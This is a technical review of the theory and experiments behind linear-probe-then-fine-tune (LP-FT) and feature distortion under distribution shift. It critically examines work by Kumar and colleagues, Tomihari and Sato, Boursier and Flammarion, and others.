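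But the kernel approximation misses part of the original effect. If the head starts at zero, the formula gives no feature movement, and fine-tuning becomes the same as linear probing. So in the two-dimensional example from the linear proof, the formula gives fine-tuning the same correct vertical prediction as probing. Under exact gradient flow, fine-tuning's vertical prediction ends a third too low, because the head first grows and then carries errors back to the features. A first-order expansion around the starting weights leaves this out. The approximation is therefore least reliable when the head starts near zero and has to grow a great deal, one of the cases that concerned Kumar and colleagues. Tomihari and Sato name the reliance on the kernel and on a single pass over the data as the main limits of their study.

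They also applied the kernel to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained weight matrices fixed and trains small added matrices of limited rank r. For a linear feature extractor, they proved that the head's part of the kernel is the same as in full fine-tuning and that the features' part is approximately σ²r times the original, where σ² is the variance of LoRA's random starting weights. Changing r or σ² therefore changes how much the features contribute. The approximation holds with probability at least 1 − 4exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4), where ε is the permitted deviation. For ranks below 38, this expression is negative for every ε between 0 and 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at the ranks of 8 or 16 that many people use.

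A large head may also worsen calibration. A network is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Enlarging the head makes the probabilities more extreme without changing the top choice, so the network can become overconfident while its accuracy stays the same. The standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides all scores by a number chosen on validation data, which amounts to shrinking the head after training.

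Tomihari and Sato tested this on RTE, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21.7 percentage points after LP-FT and 21.2 after plain fine-tuning, and temperature scaling reduced these to 5.5 and 5.1 respectively. In the worst confidence band, the gap was 64.0 points after LP-FT and 53.1 after plain fine-tuning, and scaling reduced these to 13.9 and 25.9. They conclude that large heads cause substantial errors in the probabilities and that scaling repairs them. Only the worst band shows a clear difference between the two methods. The average gap gives little support to the claim about large heads, because plain fine-tuning was almost as badly calibrated even though its head stayed small.

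### How long to probe

The remaining error and the size of the head both depend on how long probing lasts. Ren (2025) examined the effect of probing length in a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. The chapter is based on *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning*, a 2023 paper with Shangmin Guo, Wonho Bae and Danica Sutherland. Ren compares training to mechanics. The gap between the predicted probabilities and the label supplies a force, and the similarity between two examples determines how much of the force from one acts on the other. A longer probe usually narrows the gap and so leaves less force to move the features during fine-tuning. Ren distinguishes strong, mild and tiny adaptation of the features, and varied probing from 0 to 200 epochs (passes over the data) on image classification, image segmentation and graph tasks.

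Changing the pretrained features less is better only if they already suit the task. If they need correcting, completing the probe first may leave too little error for fine-tuning to correct them. The two-dimensional linear example shows this when it starts from the features (0.5, 0.866) instead of the true (0.6, 0.8). The table shows where fine-tuning ends if probing stops before the head reaches its final value of 1.2.

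| Head when probing stops | Horizontal feature after fine-tuning | Prediction on the vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no probing) | 0.859 | 0.605 |
| 0.6 | 0.740 | 0.702 |
| 0.826 | 0.649 | 0.800 |
| 1.2 (complete) | 0.500 | 1.039 |

The longer the probe, the less fine-tuning moves the horizontal feature from its starting value of 0.5. Without probing, fine-tuning moves it far past the true value of 0.6, and after a complete probe it does not move. Stopping the probe about two-thirds of the way through gives the right answer on the vertical axis.

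Finding that point in practice is difficult because all four networks fit the training example exactly, so ID accuracy does not distinguish them. Stopping early is also not always better. With the features (0.7, 0.714), which give the vertical axis too little weight, every partial probe leads to a prediction further below 0.8 than the complete probe does. The length of probing is therefore a setting to tune, and probing to the end, as in the original recipe, is one option.

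### When the pretrained network lacks a feature

Proposition 3.7, the formal support for LP-FT, assumes that pretraining has supplied every feature the task needs. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied the case in which one is missing. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs it if it is positive and zero otherwise. An input x consists of d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, and its target is

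y = max(0, w₁⋆·x) + … + max(0, wₘ₊₁⋆·x).

Each term is one feature, and the correct head gives every feature a weight of 1. Pretraining has found the first m directions exactly. The remaining unit starts with tiny weights in a random direction. Fine-tuning has to turn this unit towards the missing direction without disturbing the other units.

Linear probing does not find the correct head here, even with unlimited data. ReLU features are never negative, so they all have positive averages, and a sum of old features can partly replace the missing one. The probe therefore fits the data best when it gives the old features too much weight.

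Boursier and Flammarion's formulas give the size of this effect. Their theorems assume that the true directions are perpendicular and of length one. If the untrained unit points in a direction perpendicular to all of them, the best head gives each old feature a weight of 1 + 1/(m + π) and the untrained feature, rescaled to length one, a weight of 1/(m + π). For m = 20, these weights are about 1.043 and 0.043. Keeping the old weights at 1 and ignoring the untrained feature would leave an average squared error of 0.5, and the probed head reduces it to about 0.36.

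The old weights have to return to 1 as the new feature forms. In the second stage of LP-FT, the lower layer trains along with the head, so the errors that correct the head also change the old features. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that LP-FT "only delays feature distortion rather than fully preventing it". They support this with an argument and simulations but do not prove it.

Their theorems concern a different remedy, training both layers together but the head much faster. They analyse the limit in which the head adjusts instantly, so it is always the best one for the current features. Each hidden unit then keeps its length and only turns, at a speed proportional to 1/α² for a unit of length α. One factor of 1/α arises because a short unit needs a large head weight to have any effect, and this weight multiplies the unit's gradient. The other arises because the same change turns a short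 vector through a larger angle than a long one. As α goes to zero, the new unit finishes turning before the old ones have noticeably moved.

Under these dynamics the new unit converges to the missing direction with high probability if m is large enough, d is at least a constant times m², and the number of training examples n is at least a constant times d. The requirement on n does not grow with the number of old features, whereas learning all m + 1 directions from scratch would take at least on the order of md examples. Convergence takes a time proportional to m to begin, because the new unit's share of the output starts at only about 1/m. The condition on d ensures that the random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to the old ones. Without it, the unit can get stuck in a wrong position under gradient flow.

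Boursier and Flammarion ran a simulation with m = 20, d = 500 and n = 4,000. They drew the true directions at random, so the directions were not exactly perpendicular. In the two-speed method, the learning rate was 0.01 for the head and 0.00001 for the hidden layer. To measure distortion, they refitted the head to the pretraining task and recorded the remaining error. If fine-tuning had damaged the old features, no new head could fully make up for the damage.

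Plain fine-tuning and LP-FT distorted the features about equally, and the two-speed method barely distorted them. LP-FT reached its lowest test loss at epoch 160, before it had learned the new feature. By epoch 5,000 it had partly learned that feature, but the test loss had risen because the old features had deteriorated. Even a small change in each unit was enough to do harm, with a cosine similarity of about 0.997 between its direction before and after training, where 1 would mean no change. All the methods except probing fitted the training data almost perfectly, so their test losses differed because they reached different solutions out of the many that fit the data. Penalizing the distance between the hidden weights and their pretrained values also kept distortion low.

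LP-FT did better in a more realistic simulation. Boursier and Flammarion pretrained a network of 100 units for a million steps on a task with 20 features, then fine-tuned it on 8,000 examples of a task that used ten of those features and a new one. LP-FT still distorted the old features, but less than plain fine-tuning. The two-speed method again caused little distortion, though good performance took more data and epochs than in the idealised simulation.

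These results concern a different kind of distortion from the one in the linear proof. The 4,000 random training examples span all 500 input dimensions, so no features stay frozen while others move. The test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the simulations measure harm to ID accuracy and provide no evidence about OOD accuracy. They undermine the broader expectation that a probed head will keep good features intact through a long fine-tuning run, but they do not refute Proposition 3.7, because they violate its assumptions.

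### Initial scale and the preference for old features

Choices made before pretraining also affect how strongly fine-tuning relies on old features. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyzed this effect in diagonal linear networks in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. In these networks, each input coordinate has one weight in the lower layer and one in the head, and the product of the two determines how much that coordinate contributes to the output. After pretraining, they reset every head weight to the same value γ and fine-tuned both layers until the training error was zero.

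Many solutions fit the data exactly, and Anguita and colleagues derived a formula for the one that gradient flow reaches. That solution depends on γ and on two properties of the weights before pretraining: their overall size c and the relative scale λ, which ranges from −1 (all the weight in the head) to 1 (all the weight in the lower layer). They distinguish four regimes, listed in the table. "Lazy" training leaves the internal representation almost unchanged and tends to spread the solution over many coordinates. "Rich" training changes the representation and favours solutions that use few coordinates.

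| Regime | Where it arises | Solution that fine-tuning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | λ near −1, γ near 0 | Few coordinates, whether or not pretraining used them |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | λ near 1, c near 0 | Many coordinates, mostly those that pretraining used |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | c or γ very large | Many coordinates, whether or not pretraining used them |
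| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Intermediate λ, small c and γ | Few coordinates, preferably among those that pretraining used |

No setting maximises both the preference for few coordinates and the reliance on pretraining, and the best compromise depends on the task. In their calculations, the network generalised best in the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime when the new task used exactly the old coordinates, and in the rich, pretraining-dependent regime when the new task used only some of them. When the new task used none of them, the network generalised best near the rich, pretraining-independent regime.

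The network of Kumar and colleagues does not clearly fit any of the four. Anguita and colleagues point out that theories of this kind mostly use densely connected linear networks with a single output, for which rich and lazy training favour the same solutions. Their own model has no probing stage, so it makes no direct prediction about LP-FT.

This qualifies the case for large heads. When γ is very large, tiny changes in the lower layer are enough to fit the new task, and they are penalized about equally for every coordinate. The solution therefore ignores what pretraining found, even though the features hardly move. The large heads that Tomihari and Sato studied came from probing, so their weights already reflected which pretrained features predict the labels, whereas a large head with equal weights contains no such information. Small feature movement is therefore not by itself evidence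 that fine-tuning is making good use of pretraining.

Anguita and colleagues also tested the three settings on a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random splits. Smaller starting weights in the early layers and a smaller overall scale both improved accuracy on the new categories. A smaller reset head helped when the number of training examples was intermediate. The ranking of the values tried for the early layers was not always consistent. The test images came from the same source as the fine-tuning images, so the experiment did not measure out-of-distribution accuracy.

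### Agreement and conflict among the theories

In all of these analyses, the head's state at the start of fine-tuning affects what happens to the features. In the linear proof, the effect depends on how well the head aligns with the best head, and in the kernel analysis it depends on the head's size and the errors it leaves. In diagonal networks, the scale of the reset head affects how much the final solution depends on pretraining. These results support the most basic part of the feature distortion claim, that a random head is a poor starting point for training every layer.

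Studies disagree on whether LP-FT prevents distortion when the task requires a new feature. Kumar and colleagues proved that it does when no feature needs to change. Boursier and Flammarion found in simulation that it does not when one feature is missing and training runs until the network fits the data. Both results can be correct, because the probed head leaves no training error in the linear proof but a good deal in the ReLU network. The kernel analysis does not settle the question because it covers only a single pass over the data, and LP-FT also did well in the early epochs of the ReLU simulation. How long the fine-tuning stage lasts and how fast the lower layers learn may matter as much as the initial head.

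Kumar and colleagues could not find an upper bound on the OOD error of LP-FT with imperfect features, and Tomihari and Sato, Boursier and Flammarion, and Anguita and colleagues do not give one either. For now, whether LP-FT improves OOD accuracy in the networks people use has to be tested by experiment.

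## The original experiments on ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested LP-FT on deep networks in the same 2022 paper as the linear proof. They trained then-current image models on six datasets and measured accuracy on ten OOD test sets. They also checked three predictions of the theory: that fine-tuning trails probing on OOD data throughout training, that the order reverses when the features are poor or the OOD data resemble the ID data, and that the features of ID images move further than those of OOD images.

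### The data and the pretrained networks

| OOD test set | Training (ID) images | What differs in the test images | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 17 kinds of animal, with black and sloth bears for "bear" | Other varieties, with brown and polar bears for "bear" | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 |
| Entity-30 | 30 broad categories, such as "fruit" and "insect" | Other varieties within each category | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 |
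| STL | CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories | Photographs from another collection, in the nine shared categories | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10 | New photographs from a near-repeat of the original procedure | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 |
| DomainNet | Sketches of 40 common kinds of object | Photographs, paintings and clip art | ResNet-50, CLIP |
| Functional Map of the World (FMoW) | Satellite images of North America | Satellite images of Africa and Europe | ResNet-50, MoCo-TP |
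| ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 categories | New photographs from a repeat of the original procedure | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet | Art, cartoons and other renditions | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
| ImageNet-A | ImageNet | Photographs that an earlier network misclassified | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet | Sketches | ViT-B/16, CLIP |

MoCo-v2 pretrains a network without labels. It makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give those copies similar features and other images different ones. MoCo-TP adapts the method to satellite images. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. It splits an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and learns how the patches relate. It was the largest CLIP model publicly available at the time.

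The pretraining data usually included images like those in the OOD test set. Living-17 and Entity-30 consist of ImageNet pictures, and the MoCo-v2 network was pretrained on all of ImageNet without labels, so its pretraining data included pictures of polar bears, but not the label "bear". The MoCo-TP network was likewise pretrained on unlabelled images from FMoW.

Kumar and colleagues deliberately chose networks whose pretraining suited the tasks, because their theory favours probing only when the pretrained features are good. With a network pretrained on ImageNet instead, they expected that fine-tuning might do better than probing on the satellite images. They did not necessarily expect probing to do better on DomainNet with that network either, because ImageNet pretraining alone gives low accuracy there. The average results therefore apply to well-matched pretraining, and the methods could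 easily rank differently with a network pretrained on less relevant data.

### The recipe

For LP-FT, Kumar and colleagues followed these steps on every dataset except ImageNet:

1. Compute the pretrained network's features for the training images and fit a head to them by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights. Try several penalty strengths and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out ID images.
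2. Attach this head to the pretrained network in place of a random one.
3. Train all the layers from that starting point, once for each of six learning rates. Keep the learning rate and the stopping point with the highest accuracy on held-out ID images.

Plain fine-tuning skipped the first two steps and started from a random head, also with six learning rates. Linear probing stopped after the first step. Training ran for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, Living-17 and Entity-30, and for 50 on the smaller DomainNet and FMoW sets. The learning rate fell gradually during each run. Kumar and colleagues ran every configuration with three random seeds and averaged the accuracies. They used OOD images only to measure the final result, to match the situation of someone who has no labels from the place where the classifier will be used.

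Because ImageNet has more than a million training images, they ran each configuration there only once, tried three learning rates instead of six and did not vary the penalty on the head. To give each procedure the same computation, they compared LP-FT, with 5 epochs of probing and then 5 of fine-tuning, with 10 epochs of plain fine-tuning. They tried learning rates of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for probing and kept the best head. For the fine-tuning stage of LP-FT they tried 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001, which were ten times lower than the rates they tried for plain fine-tuning (0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001).

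They chose the lower range because LP-FT had reached its best ID accuracy at lower rates on the other datasets, and they report that the comparisons were not very sensitive to the choice. But a lower learning rate moves the features less, whatever the starting head. LP-FT here combines a better starting head with a lower fine-tuning rate, and the accuracies do not show how much each contributed.

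### Accuracy

On average, fine-tuning was 2.2 points more accurate than probing on the six ID test sets and 6.9 points less accurate on the ten OOD test sets. LP-FT had the highest average accuracy on both. The table shows five of the ten shifts, with accuracies in per cent.

| Shift | ID: FT | ID: LP | ID: LP-FT | OOD: FT | OOD: LP | OOD: LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.6 | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
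| CIFAR-10 to STL | 97.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-R | 81.7 | 79.7 | 81.7 | 52.4 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| FMoW | 56.5 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Average of all six ID and ten OOD test sets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

LP-FT worked as intended in the STL experiment. Probing was 5.5 points less accurate than fine-tuning on new CIFAR-10 images but 2.7 points more accurate on STL. LP-FT matched fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and beat both methods on STL by more than five points.

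Three test sets account for most of probing's average lead over fine-tuning. Probing led by 24 points on DomainNet and by 18 points each on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. These leads make up 60 of the net 69 points summed over all ten test sets, and probing's average lead on the other seven was little more than one point. The ten results are also not independent, because the four ImageNet test sets share one trained classifier per method and the two CIFAR test sets share another.

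All three of the large gaps involve networks that started from CLIP. Kumar and colleagues wrote that the OOD gap between the methods grows as pretrained features improve, which would explain this if CLIP's features are better. Their additional runs on Living-17 do not fit that explanation well. When they replaced the MoCo-v2 network with a CLIP network of the same ResNet-50 design, probing's OOD accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6%, so CLIP's features were worse for this task. Fine-tuning's accuracy fell much further, from 78% to 67%, and probing's lead grew from 4 points to 11. Something about CLIP networks other than how well their features suit the task may make them easy to damage by fine-tuning.

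DomainNet had the largest gap, but it does not show a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, because fine-tuning was worse than probing even on new sketches, by 5 points. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set, with about 20,000 images, may be too small. But FMoW's is about the same size, and there fine-tuning beat probing on ID data by 7 points. On DomainNet, fine-tuning trailed probing most on photographs. A linear probe trained only on sketches classified 87% of photographs correctly, almost matching its accuracy on new sketches, while the fine-tuned network classified 55% correctly.

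The evidence that LP-FT beats fine-tuning on OOD data is much stronger than the evidence that it beats probing. LP-FT scored higher than fine-tuning on every OOD test set, by 9.6 points on average, although its lead on ImageNetV2 was only 0.1. Its average lead over probing was 2.7 points, mostly from the two CIFAR test sets. On Living-17, DomainNet and FMoW, the 90% confidence intervals of LP-FT and probing overlap. The caption in the conference paper describes LP-FT as the best on all ten datasets, but on Entity-30 it scored 62.3% and probing scored 63.2%, again with overlapping intervals.

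Probing beat LP-FT on OOD data in two more comparisons on Living-17. With the CLIP ResNet-50, LP-FT scored 77.0% and probing 78.6%. With the CLIP vision transformer, the scores were 86.1% and 87.6%. LP-FT closed 86% of the OOD gap between fine-tuning and probing with the ResNet-50 and 75% with the vision transformer, and it had the highest ID accuracy of the three methods in both cases. But its fine-tuning stage lowered OOD accuracy by about 1.5 points in each case, while raising ID accuracy by 0.9 and 0.5 points. This is consistent with the theory, because its guarantee for LP-FT covers only perfect features.

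In the ImageNet comparison, Kumar and colleagues also used augmentation (random crops and mirror images of the training pictures) for fine-tuning but not for probing or LP-FT, following the practice of Kornblith's group. To check whether augmentation had hurt fine-tuning on unusual images, they ran fine-tuning without it, and accuracy fell on both ID and OOD data. They give no figures for this run, but the drop is enough to rule out augmentation as the reason fine-tuning did worse.

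They trained each ImageNet configuration only once, so those results have no confidence intervals, and differences such as 71.6% against 71.5% on ImageNetV2 are too small to be meaningful. The gaps of 18 points or more on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are far larger than the variation between seeds on the other datasets, where the widest confidence interval was ±3.5 points.

### When fine-tuning should lose

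In the linear model, a fine-tuned network has OOD error throughout training, so stopping early cannot remove that error. To test this in real networks, Kumar and colleagues used accuracy on the OOD test set itself to choose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning and the penalty strength for probing. Nobody could do this in practice, but it gives each method its best case.

Fine-tuning's average accuracy rose from 59.3% to 61.3%, and probing's rose from 66.2% to 67.1%. Probing stayed ahead on seven of the eight test sets where it had led, though its lead on STL shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6. On the eighth, FMoW, fine-tuning took the lead with 40.2% against 37.1%.

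The FMoW result shows how much the choice of stopping point can matter. Fine-tuning gained 8 points there from better selection alone, so the network had passed through a state that did well on Africa and Europe, and selection on North American images had missed it. The uncertainty is large because the interval for fine-tuning extends 3.1 points either way and just reaches the score for probing. But the result does not fit the longer version of the paper, where Kumar and colleagues summarise their finding as fine-tuning never outperforming probing at any point in training. Elsewhere in that version, they limit the claim to cases with good features and a large shift. They could exempt FMoW by arguing that its features are poor, which they suggest as a possible reason for LP-FT's low ID accuracy there.

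Kumar and colleagues also tested the effect of feature quality by adapting a network pretrained with MoCo-v1, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% lower than that of its successor, MoCo-v2, to Living-17. With the MoCo-v1 features, fine-tuning was more accurate than probing on both OOD data (71% to 66%) and ID data (96% to 92%). With the MoCo-v2 features, probing had been more accurate on OOD data (82% to 78%). The poorer features lowered OOD accuracy by 16 points for probing and only 7 for fine-tuning, as one would expect if fine-tuning can repair features and probing cannot.

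This is one comparison on one dataset. The theory measures feature quality by the feature error ε, which can't be computed for a real task because nobody knows the ideal features. ID accuracy is the obvious substitute, but it was not a reliable guide here. With the MoCo-v1 features, probing scored 92% on ID data but did worse than fine-tuning on OOD data. On FMoW, probing scored only 49% on ID data, which suggests poor features, but still did better than fine-tuning on OOD data under the standard selection. The percentages are not directly comparable, since the first task has 17 categories and the second has 62, but an engineer could not have used either one to decide which method to choose.

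The theory also predicts that fine-tuning does little harm when the new data closely resemble the old. Fine-tuning beat probing on two test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, and these are the two whose creators copied the original collection procedure. On CIFAR-10.1, fine-tuning scored 92.3%, probing 82.7% and LP-FT 93.5%. The theory therefore correctly predicted the direction of all ten comparisons under the standard selection, if one accepts that the features for FMoW were good enough. Its predictions about similar data are not very distinctive, however, because fine-tuning is better on ID data and almost any explanation would predict that it stays better on a near-copy.

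### How far the features moved

The accuracy results could have had causes other than feature distortion, so Kumar and colleagues also measured how much the features changed. For each held-out image, they computed the features before and after fine-tuning and measured the Euclidean distance between the two vectors. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved ID features by 0.0188 on average and OOD features by 0.0167, while LP-FT moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009. The table gives the distances, multiplied by 100, for all five tasks that used a ResNet-50.

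| Dataset | FT, ID images | FT, OOD images | LP-FT, ID images | LP-FT, OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and STL | 2.23 | 1.70 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Entity-30 | 3.05 | 2.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Living-17 | 1.88 | 1.67 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| DomainNet | 207.6 | 160.0 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| FMoW | 4.87 | 5.62 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Kumar and colleagues read these figures as confirmation, because the ID features moved further than the OOD features in nine of ten comparisons, counting fine-tuning and LP-FT separately on each of the five datasets. But the features hardly moved under LP-FT, and the intervals for ID and OOD images overlap or touch on four of the five datasets. Only the five comparisons under plain fine-tuning bear on the explanation, and in four of them the ID features moved further, as predicted.

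The differences between ID and OOD feature movement are also modest. In the linear model, the features of an input perpendicular to the training data do not move. In the real networks, OOD features moved 89% as far as ID features on Living-17, 85% as far on Entity-30, and about three-quarters as far on STL and DomainNet. On FMoW they moved 15% further. These networks therefore do not fit the plain-language version of the theory, in which training moves the familiar features and leaves the others almost where they were.

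These measurements can be consistent with the linear theorem. Only the part of an input inside the ID subspace affects how far its features move, and that part may be as large for a satellite image of Kenya as for one of Ohio. The Kenya image's features would then move just as far, while the part outside the subspace still caused errors. But if the theory allows the features of ordinary OOD images to move as far as those of ID images, finding that they move slightly less cannot be strong evidence for it.

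Distance is also an imperfect measure of distortion. It counts a uniform rescaling of the features, which a matching change to the head would cancel. It can also miss distortion, because two groups of images could move the same distance in different directions, and a head that suited one group might fail on the other. Nor does the difference between how far ID and OOD features moved track the loss in accuracy. Fine-tuning trailed probing by 4.4 points on Living-17 and 4.6 on FMoW, although ID features moved further on Living-17 and OOD features moved further on FMoW.

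The fall in movement under LP-FT is much clearer. ID features moved about nine times less than under plain fine-tuning on FMoW, 17 times less on Living-17 and over a thousand times less on DomainNet. The theory predicts this for a head that already fits the features, but so does the older case for training new layers first, which doesn't depend on uneven changes. The lower learning rate that suited LP-FT would also reduce movement, as would a larger head, which Tomihari and Sato later identified as a separate effect of probing, and the measurements cannot separate these causes.

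DomainNet has the largest feature movement and the largest loss of accuracy. Its distances can't be compared with those on the other datasets, because different pretrained networks produce features of different sizes and Kumar and colleagues did not divide by the length of the vectors. The two methods can still be compared on DomainNet, because both started from the same CLIP network. Fine-tuning from a random head changed the features about a thousand times more than fine-tuning from a probed head, and accuracy was lower on sketches, photographs, paintings and clip art. This looks more like general damage than like features that fit the training data and fail elsewhere.

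On CIFAR-10, LP-FT moved the features of held-out images by only 0.0007 on average, yet it raised ID accuracy from probing's 91.8% to 97.5%. Plain fine-tuning moved them 32 times further and scored 97.3%. LP-FT also beat probing by 5.6 points on STL and 10.8 on CIFAR-10.1. A large head could explain why such small feature changes had so large an effect, but Kumar and colleagues did not report the size of their heads.

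### Other ways to protect the features

If distortion causes the loss of accuracy, other methods that limit it should help too. Kumar and colleagues tried three on Living-17, again with the MoCo-v2 network. One trained the head at ten times the learning rate of the other layers, so that the head could adapt before the features changed much. Another penalized moving the feature extractor's weights away from their pretrained values. The third, called side-tuning, froze the pretrained network, trained a second ResNet-50 from random weights, and added its features to the frozen ones.

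| Method on Living-17 | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97.1 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuning, head learning rate 10 times higher | 97.2 | 80.4 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty on weight changes | 97.1 | 80.0 |
| Side-tuning | 95.5 | 81.0 |
| Linear probing | 96.5 | 82.2 |
| LP-FT | 97.8 | 82.6 |

All three methods raised OOD accuracy over plain fine-tuning, by 2.3 to 3.3 points, and the faster head and the penalty did so without losing any ID accuracy. These gains give some support to the general idea that changing the features does harm. LP-FT had higher ID and OOD accuracy than all three. Extra tuning doesn't explain its lead, because the penalty method was tuned over 30 combinations of settings and LP-FT over six learning rates.

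The comparison is less favourable to LP-FT in other respects. LP-FT's OOD lead over probing was 0.4 points, within the uncertainty, and Kumar and colleagues tested only one dataset and one ratio between the learning rates, ten to one. Boursier and Flammarion's later simulation used a thousand to one, so a weak result at ten to one is little evidence about their method. Kumar and colleagues also chose the penalty strength by ID accuracy, which would favour weak penalties if stronger ones protected OOD accuracy but slightly lowered ID accuracy. They called for a more extensive study of both methods.

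Side-tuning shows that freezing the pretrained network does not guarantee high accuracy. It was the least accurate method in the table on ID data, even though its second network had more than 23 million trainable weights. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this network had to learn its features almost from scratch, which is difficult with about 40,000 examples. Side-tuning also scored 1.2 points below linear probing on OOD data, although both methods kept the pretrained features frozen. A new network trained only on ID images can add features that work poorly on OOD images, and these can spoil predictions that a linear probe gets right.

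### Effective robustness

LP-FT often had higher ID accuracy than fine-tuning, and models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too. Some of LP-FT's OOD advantage might therefore come from its higher ID accuracy. Effective robustness, which Andreassen and colleagues tracked during fine-tuning, accounts for this by measuring how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what its ID accuracy would predict.

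Linear probing easily passes this test on most of the shifts. Its ID accuracy was lower than fine-tuning's, so its OOD accuracy should have been lower too, but it was higher. For LP-FT, Kumar and colleagues compared networks with equal ID accuracy. For each method, they chose a checkpoint from earlier in training on CIFAR-10 that scored exactly 97.2% on ID data. On STL, the LP-FT network scored 90.2% and the fine-tuned one 81.8%. Because their ID accuracy was the same, this 8.4-point advantage cannot come from LP-FT producing a generally better classifier.

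They also plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy on Living-17 for three pretrained networks: the MoCo-v2 ResNet-50, the CLIP ResNet-50 and the CLIP vision transformer. The lines for probing and LP-FT both lay above the line for fine-tuning, though three networks is a small sample. They made no such comparison for DomainNet, where LP-FT's ID accuracy was 7 points higher than fine-tuning's. A good part of LP-FT's 25-point OOD advantage there could reflect a better classifier overall, although an ID difference of that size would rarely account for all of it.

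Kumar and colleagues considered these gains notable because large studies led by Rohan Taori in 2020 and John Miller in 2021 had found that few methods raise effective robustness. But the gains seem to depend on a large shift. On ImageNetV2, fine-tuning had an ID accuracy of 81.7% and an OOD accuracy of 71.5%, while probing had 79.7% and 69.7%. The fit by Andreassen and colleagues gives expected OOD accuracies of about 71% and 69% at those ID accuracies. Neither method had more than about a percentage point of effective robustness, so they differed little by this measure.

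A method can also have higher effective robustness and still produce a worse classifier for some uses. On FMoW, probing had higher effective robustness than fine-tuning. It was more accurate on images from Africa and Europe (36.6% against 32.0%) but less accurate on images from North America (49.1% against 56.5%), so someone who needed to classify only North American images would lose more than seven points of accuracy by using it.

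## Later tests on image models

In the 2022 experiments, LP-FT started with a better head than plain fine-tuning but also used a lower learning rate, and the gaps between methods were largest for CLIP networks. Later experiments changed the training algorithm, the starting head and the kind of robustness tested. Fine-tuning often damaged pretrained networks in these tests too, but how much depended heavily on the training setup, and in one set of experiments a probed head was the worst starting head.

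### The optimizer and the first layer

Ananya Kumar, the lead author of the original paper, returned to the subject the same year in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which compared two optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes in the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, with some momentum from earlier steps. AdamW also keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the step by the square root of that average. If one weight has a steady gradient of 5 and another a steady gradient of 1, SGD moves the first five times as far as the second, whereas AdamW moves both by about the same amount.

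They fine-tuned seven networks, always starting from a random head, on five datasets with OOD tests. The original paper had also used Living-17 and DomainNet (training on sketches and testing on photographs). In FMoW, the training set now consisted of satellite images from all over the world, and the test set of images from Africa in a later year. The task in Camelyon is to find tumours in tissue slides, with different hospitals for training and testing. In Waterbirds, the training pictures mostly show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, but that pairing does not hold in the test pictures. For each run they tried six learning rates and chose one by ID accuracy. The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five datasets.

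| Pretrained network | SGD | AdamW | SGD, first layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | 66.8 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained with labels | 75.8 | 75.6 | 77.0 |
| DINO ViT-B/16, pretrained without labels | 68.2 | 70.7 | 71.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network | 77.3 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| BiT ResNet-50 | 73.1 | 73.6 | 74.4 |
| BiT ResNet-101 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
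| Average | 72.0 | 76.0 | 76.7 |

AdamW beat SGD by an average of 4.0 points on OOD data and 1.2 on ID data. To find out why, Kumar, Shen and colleagues measured the gradient of every layer before training began. In the vision transformers and the ConvNeXt, the first layer, called the embedding layer, had a far larger gradient than the others, about five times as large in the CLIP ViT-B/16. In a vision transformer, this layer turns each patch of the image into a vector and holds less than 1% of the weights. SGD uses one learning rate for the whole network, so a rate high enough for the other layers is too high for the embedding layer.

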